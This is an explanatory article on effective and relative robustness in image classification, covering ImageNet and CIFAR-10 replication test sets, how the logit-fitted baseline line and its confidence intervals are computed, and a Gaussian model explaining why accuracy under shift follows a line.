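# Effective robustness: measuring accuracy under distribution shift against a fitted baseline

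## Why accuracy under shift is compared with ordinary accuracy

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model performs on data that differ from its training data. It compares the model's accuracy on such data with the accuracy expected of an ordinary model of the same general skill. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) introduced the measure for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list.

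Measuring effective robustness requires two test scores. Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a distribution, roughly all the examples that one way of collecting data could produce. A developer trains a classifier on one sample and tests it on a second, held-back sample from the same distribution. Accuracy on the held-back sample is in-distribution (ID) accuracy, the figure that papers and leaderboards ordinarily report. It predicts performance on more data from that distribution, but real users rarely have data of exactly the same kind. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) mentions a kitchen robot that has to work in many different homes, and satellite-image software that should still work next year. Accuracy on a test set for the same task from another distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the change between the two distributions is a distribution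 shift.

Researchers create synthetic shifts by altering existing test images, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. A natural shift is a difference between sets of unmodified real images, and nobody can specify exactly what changed. Effective robustness was a response to natural shifts in particular. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over only weakly or not at all to natural ones.

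### The test sets

Much of this work measures ID accuracy on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog. Its makers collected pictures through image search engines, showed each one to several crowd workers, and kept those that a convincing majority matched to the proposed class. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with 60,000 thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Paid students picked them from Tiny Images, a noisy collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns.

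Seven shifted test sets recur alongside these two:

- CIFAR-10.1: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, repeated the CIFAR-10 procedure on about 2,000 unused pictures from Tiny Images.
- CIFAR-10.2 is a further reproduction of CIFAR-10, whose makers also followed the original procedure closely.
- ImageNet-V2: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the ImageNet procedure to get 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals.
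- ObjectNet: Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, collected pictures of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-R: Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr, and had crowd workers and then graduate students filter them.
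- ImageNet-Sketch: Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, ran Google Image searches for "sketch of" each class name, cleaned the results by hand, and ended with 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A: Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and kept 7,500 that ResNet-50, a widely used network, got wrong.

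Unlike the other shifted sets, ImageNet-A contains only images selected because a model misclassified them. From 81,413 dragonfly photographs, the ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, a second filter for variety left 1,452, and the makers chose 80 of those by hand. When a shifted set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, Taori and colleagues compute ID accuracy on the same classes, because choosing among 200 options is easier than choosing among 1,000.

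### The replication studies

The replications were originally meant to check whether progress on CIFAR-10 was real. By 2018 researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same test images for almost ten years, and they might have selected models that happened to do well on those images. Recht and colleagues tested this with new images that no model had been run on. They traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search keyword in Tiny Images and matched the mix of keywords in the new set. The mix matters more than one would guess, since the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber". One author then took the role of the student annotator, and a second took the role of the researcher who checks the annotator's choices. Nobody ran a classifier on the new images until the set was complete.

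All 30 models lost accuracy, with drops of 4 to 10 percentage points for the deep networks. The follow-up a year later covered more models and both benchmarks. There the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These are some of the results that Recht and colleagues report for the follow-up:

| Benchmark | Model | Original test (%) | New test (%) | Drop (points) |
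|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet-large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Models ranked in almost the same order on the new tests as on the old ones, and a straight line predicted a model's new score well from its old score. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

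That regularity helped to settle where the drop came from. Write A for accuracy, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the distributions behind them. Then the drop splits into three parts:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The last bracket is random variation in which images were sampled. With 10,000 images it should stay within about one point, too little to explain a loss of 11. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test images. If it were the main cause, the later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, and that they could not detect this from their data. That leaves the middle bracket, which is the effect of systematic differences between the new and old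 images that remained despite the care taken to match them.

### Whether the drop is the models' fault

If accuracy drops only because the new images are worse, we learn little about the models from the drop. Recht and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. For each picture they recorded a selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that it showed the stated class. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates. On the standard version, whose selection frequency averaged 0.73, accuracy was on average 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on a version averaging 0.85, and 2.1 points higher on a version made of the most-selected pictures, which averaged 0.93. So the size of the drop depends heavily on how clearly a picture must show its class to be included.

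The standard version of ImageNet-V2 was supposed to match the original ImageNet on selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that it fell short. Only about ten workers rated each picture, so the measured frequencies were noisy. The Flickr pool also contained many doubtful pictures that the original ImageNet makers would have thrown out, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins seem to be two-headed until they are flipped again. When 40 new workers rated each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After correcting for this mismatch, Engstrom and colleagues estimate that only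 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remain unexplained, give or take 1.5.

This is a serious correction to the account of the replication, but it leaves open whether a competent classifier should do worse on the less clear-cut pictures. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people. Five labelers trained on the ImageNet classes, then labeled 1,000 pictures from each test set, shuffled together, over 28 days. Any correct label counted, since a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse. Each labeler's accuracy on the two sets differed by no more than one percentage point. The best labeler scored 97.3% on the original set and 96.5% on the replication, while ResNet-50 fell from 84.2% to 75.7%, and a network trained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

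The labelers were the study's own authors, and there were only five of them. Three had reviewed labels for these pictures earlier, but they stayed away from the data for six months before training, and the two newcomers did just as well. The result is best read as showing that at least some people can do this task without losing accuracy under the shift, so the models' drop counts as a failing of the models. It is also compatible with the work of Engstrom and colleagues, because crowd workers may agree less often about a picture that a careful labeler with a 400-page guide still gets right.

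None of this requires people to be more accurate than machines on ordinary ImageNet. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports two later models that beat the best of the five labelers across all ImageNet classes, though not on the classes of inanimate objects. That comparison used only original ImageNet pictures, so it doesn't show how people and models compare under the shift.

Wrong labels are a harder problem. Using a recent relabeling, Guo (2026) estimates in *Hard or Mislabeled?* that 11.1% of the labels in the ImageNet validation set are wrong, and one annotator's blind check gives about 10% for ImageNet-A. Because these rates are similar, the errors should roughly cancel in a comparison of the two sets. But wrong labels are more common among the hardest images. Of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers in one group missed, 67% had a wrong label. Images with several valid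 labels cause similar trouble because the usual scoring accepts only one. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that five randomly chosen models scored higher on ImageNet-V2 images with a single valid label, perhaps because models lose credit for correct answers on the others. These labeling problems are a reason to be somewhat cautious about small differences between very accurate models.

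### Models that start from other data

The replication studies mostly concerned models trained on the benchmark's own training set. Many later models are first trained on a different, usually much larger, dataset, a step called pretraining. The pretrained network can then be used for the task in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on the task's own training set and typically adjusts the whole network. A linear probe keeps the network frozen and uses the task's data to train only a linear classifier on the network's features, the list of numbers it produces for each image.

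Zero-shot use means applying a model to a task without training it on that task's data. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with text, so a user can give it the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and take the name that best fits a picture. Although ImageNet is not such a model's training distribution in the usual sense, researchers still call its ImageNet accuracy "in-distribution" because ImageNet is the reference for their comparisons.

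### Two models and two rankings

One way to test whether a new training method makes classifiers more robust is to compare models trained with and without it on shifted data. Taori and colleagues use an invented pair of models to show the problem with this comparison. The first model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

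Anyone who has to deploy one of the two models on the shifted data should choose the second, because its accuracy there is higher (76 versus 75). But neither ranking is enough to determine whether the developer's claim is true.

OOD accuracy fails as a measure of robustness because it is confounded by ordinary accuracy, which raises the OOD score whether or not a method improves robustness. In the table above, replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152 adds 23 points on the new ImageNet test, but it also adds almost 22 points on the old one. A general improvement in image recognition explains the gain, without any special ability to handle unfamiliar pictures.

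The drop in accuracy under shift also depends on ordinary accuracy, so it can mislead as a measure of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the drop shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9 as models got better. It can also shrink because a model gets worse. A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common classes scores about 10% on any test set, so its drop is about zero. In the ImageNet-R experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, a plain ResNet-50 scored 92.1% on ordinary pictures of the 200 classes and 36.1% on the renditions, a drop of 56 points. A version with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, scored 74.9% and 31.4%. Its drop of 43.5 points was the smallest of the ten models compared, even though it was less accurate than the plain network on both tests.

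Another model in the same experiment is more informative. Its makers trained it with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, which add distorted copies of the training pictures. It scored 92.0% on ordinary pictures, practically the same as the plain network, and 46.8% on the renditions, almost 11 points more. Here a difference in ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gain, because there is hardly any difference. (The result is also a counterexample to the weak transfer that Taori and colleagues saw, since augmentation of this kind helps against synthetic corruptions as well.)

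Finding a matched pair like this takes luck. The models at 80% and 90% have no such partner, and a method that changes robustness will often change ordinary accuracy too. The comparison therefore needs an estimate of how an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy would have done on the shifted test. The regularity that Recht and colleagues found by chance makes this estimate possible. A line fitted to many ordinary models gives the expected OOD accuracy, and only a model's accuracy beyond that value counts in its favor.

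## How effective and relative robustness are calculated

An effective robustness score is the vertical distance between a model and the line fitted to ordinary models. Taori and colleagues describe the original calculation in an appendix to their paper, and later studies mostly follow it. It has six steps:

1. Choose an ID test set and an OOD test set for the same task, and keep only the classes that occur in both.
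2. Run the baseline models on both test sets and record two accuracies for each. Taori and colleagues use only "standard" models here, meaning models with no robustness method and no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set.
3. Transform every accuracy with the logit function (or the similar probit function).
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed pairs by least squares, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis.
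5. Transform the line back to ordinary accuracies. The result is the baseline function β, which turns an ID accuracy into the OOD accuracy expected of an ordinary model.
6. Run the model of interest on both test sets, and subtract the expected OOD accuracy from the actual one.

For a model f, effective robustness is therefore

ρ(f) = acc_ood(f) − β(acc_id(f))

A model on the line has a ρ of zero. A positive ρ means the model does better on the shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts, and a negative ρ means it does worse.

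### Fitting the line

The logit of an accuracy a, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The quantity inside the logarithm is the number of right answers per wrong answer. At 76% accuracy there are about 3.17 right answers for each wrong one, so the logit is 1.15. At 50% the logit is 0, and below 50% it is negative. The logit stretches both ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04 to the logit, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. This is sensible because going from 98% to 99% halves a model's errors. Taori and colleagues used the logit for a more practical reason, as it gave the best straight-line fits to their data.

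The probit does much the same job:

probit(a) = Φ⁻¹(a)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the probit of an accuracy a is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability a. The probit of 76% is 0.71. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit and fits its baseline to models trained from scratch on the reference dataset. The choice of scale can change which models look robust, but the steps of the calculation are the same.

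Now write u for a baseline model's ID logit and v for its OOD logit. Least squares finds the slope w and intercept b that minimize the sum of (v − wu − b)² over all baseline models. The solution is

w = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / Σ(u − ū)²

b = v̄ − w·ū

where ū and v̄ are averages. The three ImageNet models in the replication table above (AlexNet, ResNet-152 and PNASNet-large) are enough to try this out. They give a slope of 0.91 and an intercept of −0.48, which is already close to what a full testbed gives.

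Undoing the logit produces the baseline function, which Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write compactly as

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

where expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the inverse of the logit. The subtraction in step 6 comes after this, so ρ is in ordinary percentage points.

### A worked example

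Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted such a line to the published replication results of Recht and colleagues. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 they found a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896. Suppose a model scores 76% on ImageNet. Then:

- logit(0.76) = 1.153
- 0.9225 × 1.153 − 0.4896 = 0.574
- expit(0.574) = 0.640

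The line predicts 64.0% on ImageNet-V2. If the model actually scores 67%, its ρ is +3.0 points. The same constants give predictions for other models:

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy (%) | Expected drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38.0 | 12.0 |
| 60 | 47.1 | 12.9 |
| 70 | 57.2 | 12.8 |
| 76 | 64.0 | 12.0 |
| 80 | 68.8 | 11.2 |
| 90 | 82.3 | 7.7 |

The last column is also the ρ a model would need to lose no accuracy under the shift. A ρ of 3 points closes a quarter of the gap for a model at 76%, but almost 40% of the gap for a model at 90%. The same ρ is therefore not quite the same achievement at different ID accuracies. The best model on ImageNet in the testbed of Taori and colleagues, a version of EfficientNet-L2 trained with an extra 300 million images, has a ρ of 1.1, because it loses 7.5 points where the line predicts 8.6.

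With a slope of 0.9225, predicted ImageNet-V2 accuracy rises more slowly than ImageNet accuracy in logits, but it can rise faster in percentage points. Near 76%, an extra point on ImageNet raises the prediction by about 1.17 points, close to the roughly 1.1 that Recht and colleagues found without any transformation.

The constants hold only for this pair of test sets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Andreassen and colleagues found a slope of 0.8318 and an intercept of −0.4736. With these values, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has an expected OOD accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 82.3% for the ImageNet pair.

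In the replication study, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNet-V2. The line predicts 66.7% on ImageNet-V2, so ρ is +0.3. Taori and colleagues report +0.27 for the same network. For PNASNet-large, the line of Andreassen and colleagues gives −0.2, but Taori and colleagues report +0.21. Taori and colleagues fitted their own line and used a copy of ImageNet-V2 saved with JPEG settings closer to those of the original images. Such small differences in method can change the sign of a score, so we can learn practically nothing about a model from a ρ of a few tenths of a point.

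### Relative robustness

A positive ρ does not mean that a training method is useful. The method could make a model worse on both test sets and still raise ρ, as long as OOD accuracy falls less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore define a companion measure, relative robustness. If f is a model without some intervention and f′ is the same model with it, then

τ(f′) = acc_ood(f′) − acc_ood(f)

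Suppose a model has 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 64% on ImageNet-V2, which puts it almost exactly on the fitted line. An intervention changes these accuracies to 70% and 60%. The line predicts 57.2% on ImageNet-V2 for a model at 70% on ImageNet, so the new model's effective robustness, ρ, is about +2.8 percentage points. Its relative robustness, τ, is 60 − 64 = −4.0 points. The intervention therefore raised effective robustness even though it made the model less accurate on ImageNet-V2.

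Some algebra shows how the two measures fit together. Substituting the definition of ρ into that of τ gives

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc_id(f′)) − β(acc_id(f))]

The first bracket is the change in effective robustness. The second is the change in OOD accuracy that an ordinary model would show after the same change in ID accuracy. In the example, they are +2.7 and −6.7, which add up to −4.0. The intervention improved OOD accuracy relative to the baseline, but it also lowered ID accuracy by six points, and the OOD loss expected from that drop was larger than the improvement.

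If an intervention does not change ID accuracy, the second bracket is zero and the two measures are equal. This is nearly the case for the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its τ on ImageNet-R is 10.7, and Taori and colleagues compute a ρ of 10.2 for it.

### Where the two measures disagree

When Taori and colleagues first measured ρ and τ in real models, the two diverged, most clearly for adversarially trained networks on two video tests, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Each test item is an "anchor" frame from a video together with up to 20 neighboring frames that look much the same to people. ID accuracy is accuracy on the anchor frames, and OOD accuracy is the share of items for which the model classifies every frame correctly.

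Averaged over the adversarially trained models in the testbed, ρ was 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. These are big scores by the standards of the field. But the average τ was −8.5 on the first test and −0.7 on the second. The τ averages cover only variants of ResNet-50, for which a plain ResNet-50 can serve as the model without the intervention. For a fair comparison ρ should cover the same variants, and then it averages 4.3 and 3.9. The table sets these beside some other cases from the same study:

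| Intervention | OOD test | ρ (points) | τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (average of ResNet-50 variants) | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 4.3 | −8.5 |
| Adversarial training (average of ResNet-50 variants) | YTBB-Robust | 3.9 | −0.7 |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | ImageNet-R | 22.7 | 5.7 |
| Training on greyscale images (ResNet-50) | YTBB-Robust, anchor frames only | 6.9 | 1.8 |
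| Training on JPEG-compressed images (ResNet-50) | YTBB-Robust, anchor frames only | 5.4 | 6.3 |

Adversarial training clearly lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies near the line, the formula above implies that the adversarially trained versions lost about 13 points because they were less accurate on the anchor frames, and regained only about 4 through extra stability across frames. The ordinary network would be the better classifier for these videos. The −0.7 on YTBB-Robust is weaker evidence of a loss. With 2,530 test items, a difference that small could be chance, and some of the individual models had a positive τ.

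The ImageNet-R case shows that adversarial training can improve both effective and relative robustness. The model in that row combines adversarial training with feature denoising, a change to the network meant to clean up its internal features. This model also lost ordinary accuracy, which explains why its τ is much smaller than its ρ, but the gain in robustness was large enough to outweigh the loss.

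The two rows for single augmentations are interesting because the measures rank them in opposite orders. Greyscale training has the higher ρ, while JPEG training adds more than three times as much OOD accuracy. (Neither method helped consistently on the other natural shifts, so these results say more about the measures than about the methods.)

High relative robustness (τ) with almost no effective robustness is much more common than the reverse. For example, replacing AlexNet with ResNet-152 gives a τ of +23 points on ImageNet-V2, but ResNet-152's accuracy is within half a point of the fitted baseline.

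Taori and colleagues conclude that a useful robustness intervention should have both a positive ρ and a positive τ. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) applies this rule to models trained on only a few examples per class and finds that interventions often fail one of the two conditions. The rule seems right for judging a method, but not for choosing a model to deploy, where OOD accuracy matters most.

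Unlike ρ, τ requires a "before" model, which creates a practical difficulty. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper asked what that model should be when the intervention is a new architecture, and there is no good general answer. Taori and colleagues avoid the problem by computing average τ only for variants of ResNet-50. A zero-shot model such as CLIP raises a similar question because it isn't a modified version of any ImageNet classifier.

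### Matching the classes

Step 1 restricts ID accuracy to the shared classes. Researchers call this class subsampling, although it involves no random sampling. The analyst drops the images of all other classes and lets the model choose only among the shared ones. Shi and colleagues, who compare models on several test sets at once, keep only the classes that appear in all of them.

The classes in two test sets don't always match one to one. The two video tests use 30 and 24 broad categories, each covering several ImageNet classes. To run ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues follow Miller and colleagues in mapping a subset of ImageNet classes to the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A poor match between classes makes the fitted line less reliable. Taori and colleagues suspect this is why their fit for the anchor frames of YTBB-Robust was noisier than the others.

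Subsampling also moves models along the horizontal axis. With only 30 broad categories to choose from, most of the models in the testbed score between 93% and 99% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. These scores would sit close together on the raw scale, but the logit scale spreads them out. Taori and colleagues also plotted their results against accuracy on all 1,000 classes and concluded that subsampling had not skewed the results.

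### How precise a score is

Each accuracy is an estimate from a finite number of images, so Taori and colleagues and Andreassen and colleagues both attach Clopper-Pearson intervals to their accuracies. If a model gets k of n images right, a 95% interval contains every true accuracy for which the probability of getting k or more right and the probability of getting k or fewer right are both at least 2.5%. The method uses exact binomial probabilities, so it works even for small test sets and for accuracies near 0% or 100%, where the usual normal approximation is inaccurate.

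ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images. For a model with a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000) = 0.0048

or 0.48 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. ID accuracy contributes some error as well. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so at 76% accuracy the standard error is 0.19 points, and the line turns this into 0.22 points of predicted OOD accuracy. Together they come to

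√(0.48² + 0.22²) = 0.53 points

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives about 1.0, so a measured ρ has to exceed roughly one point to be distinguishable from zero. A model whose true ρ was one point would pass this test only about half the time. Its true ρ would have to be about 1.5 points for it to pass four times out of five.

That threshold is high for ImageNet-V2, where few models in the testbed have a ρ of even one point. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes is well above it, with a ρ of 2.1. The best of several models trained on a billion Instagram images has a ρ of about 1.5, which is also probably a real effect. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images has a ρ of −0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero.

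Testing many models makes false alarms more likely. Among 204 models, 95% intervals would miss the true accuracy about ten times on average. Taori and colleagues use 99.5% intervals, which would miss about once. These intervals are wider, at about ±1.35 points for a model with 64% accuracy on ImageNet-V2.

The calculation above is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats the line as if it were fitted to results on different images, when in fact the baseline models are tested on the same ones. If the 10,000 images happen to be a little easy, every model scores higher and the line moves up too, so part of the error cancels.

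The same applies to τ, which compares two models on the same images. The width of its confidence interval depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 20% of 10,000 images, a τ of −4.0 has a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give ±1.3 points.

Smaller test sets give much less precise accuracy estimates. ImageNet-Vid-Robust has 1,109 items, so the interval for a single model at 65% accuracy is about ±2.8 points. CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, which gives about ±1.6 points for a model at 85%.

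The fitted line is uncertain too. Taori and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They resample the baseline models with replacement, fit a line to the new set, and repeat this 1,000 times. The band that holds the middle 95% of the lines shows how much β depends on which models happened to be in the testbed, but not whether those were the right models to include.

Fitting a good line requires baseline models with a wide range of accuracies. Shi and colleagues get this range by training extra, weaker models on random fractions of the training data. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) has only 24 baseline models, with ID accuracies from 82.5% to 89.3%, and acknowledges that they are not enough to determine the line. The study therefore uses the distance from the line only as a side check on its main measure. Later training checkpoints tended to lie lower relative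 to the line for every usable choice of baseline models, but the correlation varied from −0.56 to −0.85, which suggests that a poor baseline can still show the direction of an effect even when it can't reliably show the size.

None of this covers the randomness of training, which arises because two runs with different random seeds give slightly different models. Andreassen and colleagues, who track ρ during training, deal with this by averaging over five runs in most of their experiments.

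### One score for several shifts

Researchers often want a single number for a whole group of shifted test sets. The usual method is to average a model's OOD accuracies first and then fit one line to the averages. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, do this for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. With the baseline accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected, they get a slope of 0.76, an intercept of −1.49 and a correlation of 0.99. Applying this line to their accuracies for three versions of ResNet-50 gives:

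| Version of ResNet-50 | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | Predicted average (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 70 | 30 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP from OpenAI, zero-shot | 60 | 44 | 23.5 | +20.5 |
| The same CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 76 | 43 | 35.1 | +7.9 |

These scores are much higher than any on ImageNet-V2 alone, partly because the average includes harder shifts with more room for improvement. A drop in ρ does not necessarily mean that a model got worse on shifted data. In the last two rows, fine-tuning cut ρ by more than 12 points, but average OOD accuracy fell by only one. Nearly all of the drop in ρ came from the 16 points of extra ImageNet accuracy, which raised the predicted OOD accuracy.

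Averaging hides where a gain comes from. A model that gains 15 points on ImageNet-R and nothing on the other four sets has the same average gain as one that gains 3 points on all five. Fitting one line to averages also generally gives a different result from computing ρ for each shift and then averaging the scores, because the logit is not linear.

Studies also differ in which accuracy they plot on the horizontal axis. Crabbé and colleagues use accuracy on the whole ImageNet test set. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) averages ID accuracy over the ImageNet class subsets that match each shifted set. The second method measures ID and shifted accuracy on the same classes, but its scores can't be compared directly with those from the first.

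The method can also be applied to text and to metrics other than accuracy. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies it to models that answer questions about a passage. It uses the F1 score instead of accuracy, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in a reference answer. The ID score comes from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension benchmark, and the OOD score is an average over several other question-answering datasets. The baseline is fitted to models fully fine-tuned on the task, so their average ρ is about zero by construction.

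## Why theory predicts a straight line, and when it does not

Effective robustness is only meaningful if ordinary models fall close to a line, and older theory gives little reason to expect that. Miller and colleagues explain that this theory typically shows only that a model's ID and OOD accuracies can differ by at most some measure of distance between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.15, a model with 80% ID accuracy could score anything from 65% to 95% under the shift. Such a bound gives a precise estimate of OOD accuracy only when the two accuracies are nearly equal. On ImageNet-V2, models lose more than ten percentage points of accuracy but still fall close to a line.

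Researchers have since proposed two better explanations, one based on the geometry of the data and the other on the fact that different models make similar mistakes.

### A Gaussian model of the shift

Miller and colleagues analyze a very simple classification problem. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers scattered around the center of its class:

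x | y ~ N(y·μ, σ²I)

One class is centered at μ and the other at −μ, and every coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of the weighted sum θᵀx.

The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity is itself Gaussian, with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The probability that it is positive is therefore

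acc_id = Φ(θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ))

and taking the probit of both sides removes Φ:

probit(acc_id) = θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ)

So the probit of a classifier's accuracy is just its signal-to-noise ratio, which makes the probit the natural scale for this problem.

The shift changes both the centers and the noise:

μ′ = αμ + κΔ

σ′ = γσ

Here α rescales the class centers, γ rescales the noise, and Δ is a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction, with κ setting how far the centers move that way. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the accuracy formula gives

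probit(acc_ood) = (α/γ)·probit(acc_id) + (κ/(γσ))·(θ/‖θ‖)ᵀΔ

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second differs between classifiers, so it could scatter them around the line. Its size depends on the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random direction, which is the inner product of two unit vectors. The squares of Δ's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. If θ is independent of Δ, the inner product has the same distribution as one of those coordinates, so it is close to zero when d is large.

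The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − ε over the draw of Δ,

|probit(acc_ood) − (α/γ)·probit(acc_id)| ≤ (κ/(γσ))·√(2 ln(2/ε) / d)

For N classifiers at once, 2/ε becomes 2N/ε, but the bound grows slowly with N because this term is inside a logarithm. Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000, σ ≈ 0.032, α = 0.7, κ = 0.5 and γ = 1. With these values, a typical deviation is 0.05 on the probit scale, or about 1.4 percentage points for a classifier with 80% OOD accuracy. At ε = 5%, the bound is 0.14 for one classifier and 0.20 for a hundred.

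Any classifier trained only on ID data meets the independence condition, whatever its loss function, regularization or training set size, because ID data contain no information about Δ. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, but nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests also followed the line in the simulation.

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1 the slope is 0.7. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.282, the line turns this into 0.897, and Φ(0.897) is 81.5%. Other values follow in the same way:

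| ID accuracy (%) | Predicted OOD accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 57.0 | 3.0 |
| 75 | 68.2 | 6.8 |
| 90 | 81.5 | 8.5 |
| 99 | 94.8 | 4.2 |

### The missing intercept

A model at 50% loses nothing in this table, because the theoretical line has no intercept. The lines that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to real results have a negative intercept, which is why a model with 50% accuracy on ImageNet should expect to lose 12 points. (They used logits, but both scales put zero at 50%.)

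The number of classes is probably part of the reason. With two balanced classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a shift cannot lower that. With 1,000 classes, guessing gives 0.1%, so a model at 50% is far above chance and has accuracy to lose. For a model with 0.1% accuracy on the original test set, the fitted ImageNet line predicts 0.10% under shift. For a model at 10%, the chance level for ten classes, the CIFAR-10 line predicts 9.1%. Both lines pass close to the chance point of their own task, which requires a negative intercept when the slope is below 1. These predictions extrapolate far below the accuracies of the fitted models, so some of the agreement may be luck.

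The Gaussian model also has no notion of some images being harder than others. An earlier model by Recht and colleagues, which Miller and colleagues review, is built on exactly that. Every image has a hardness and every classifier has a skill. Suppose a classifier of skill s gets an image of hardness h right with probability Φ(s − h), and hardness follows a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. Its accuracy is then Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v)). With m′ and v′ for the new images, eliminating s gives

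probit(acc_ood) = √((1 + v)/(1 + v′))·probit(acc_id) + (m − m′)/√(1 + v′)

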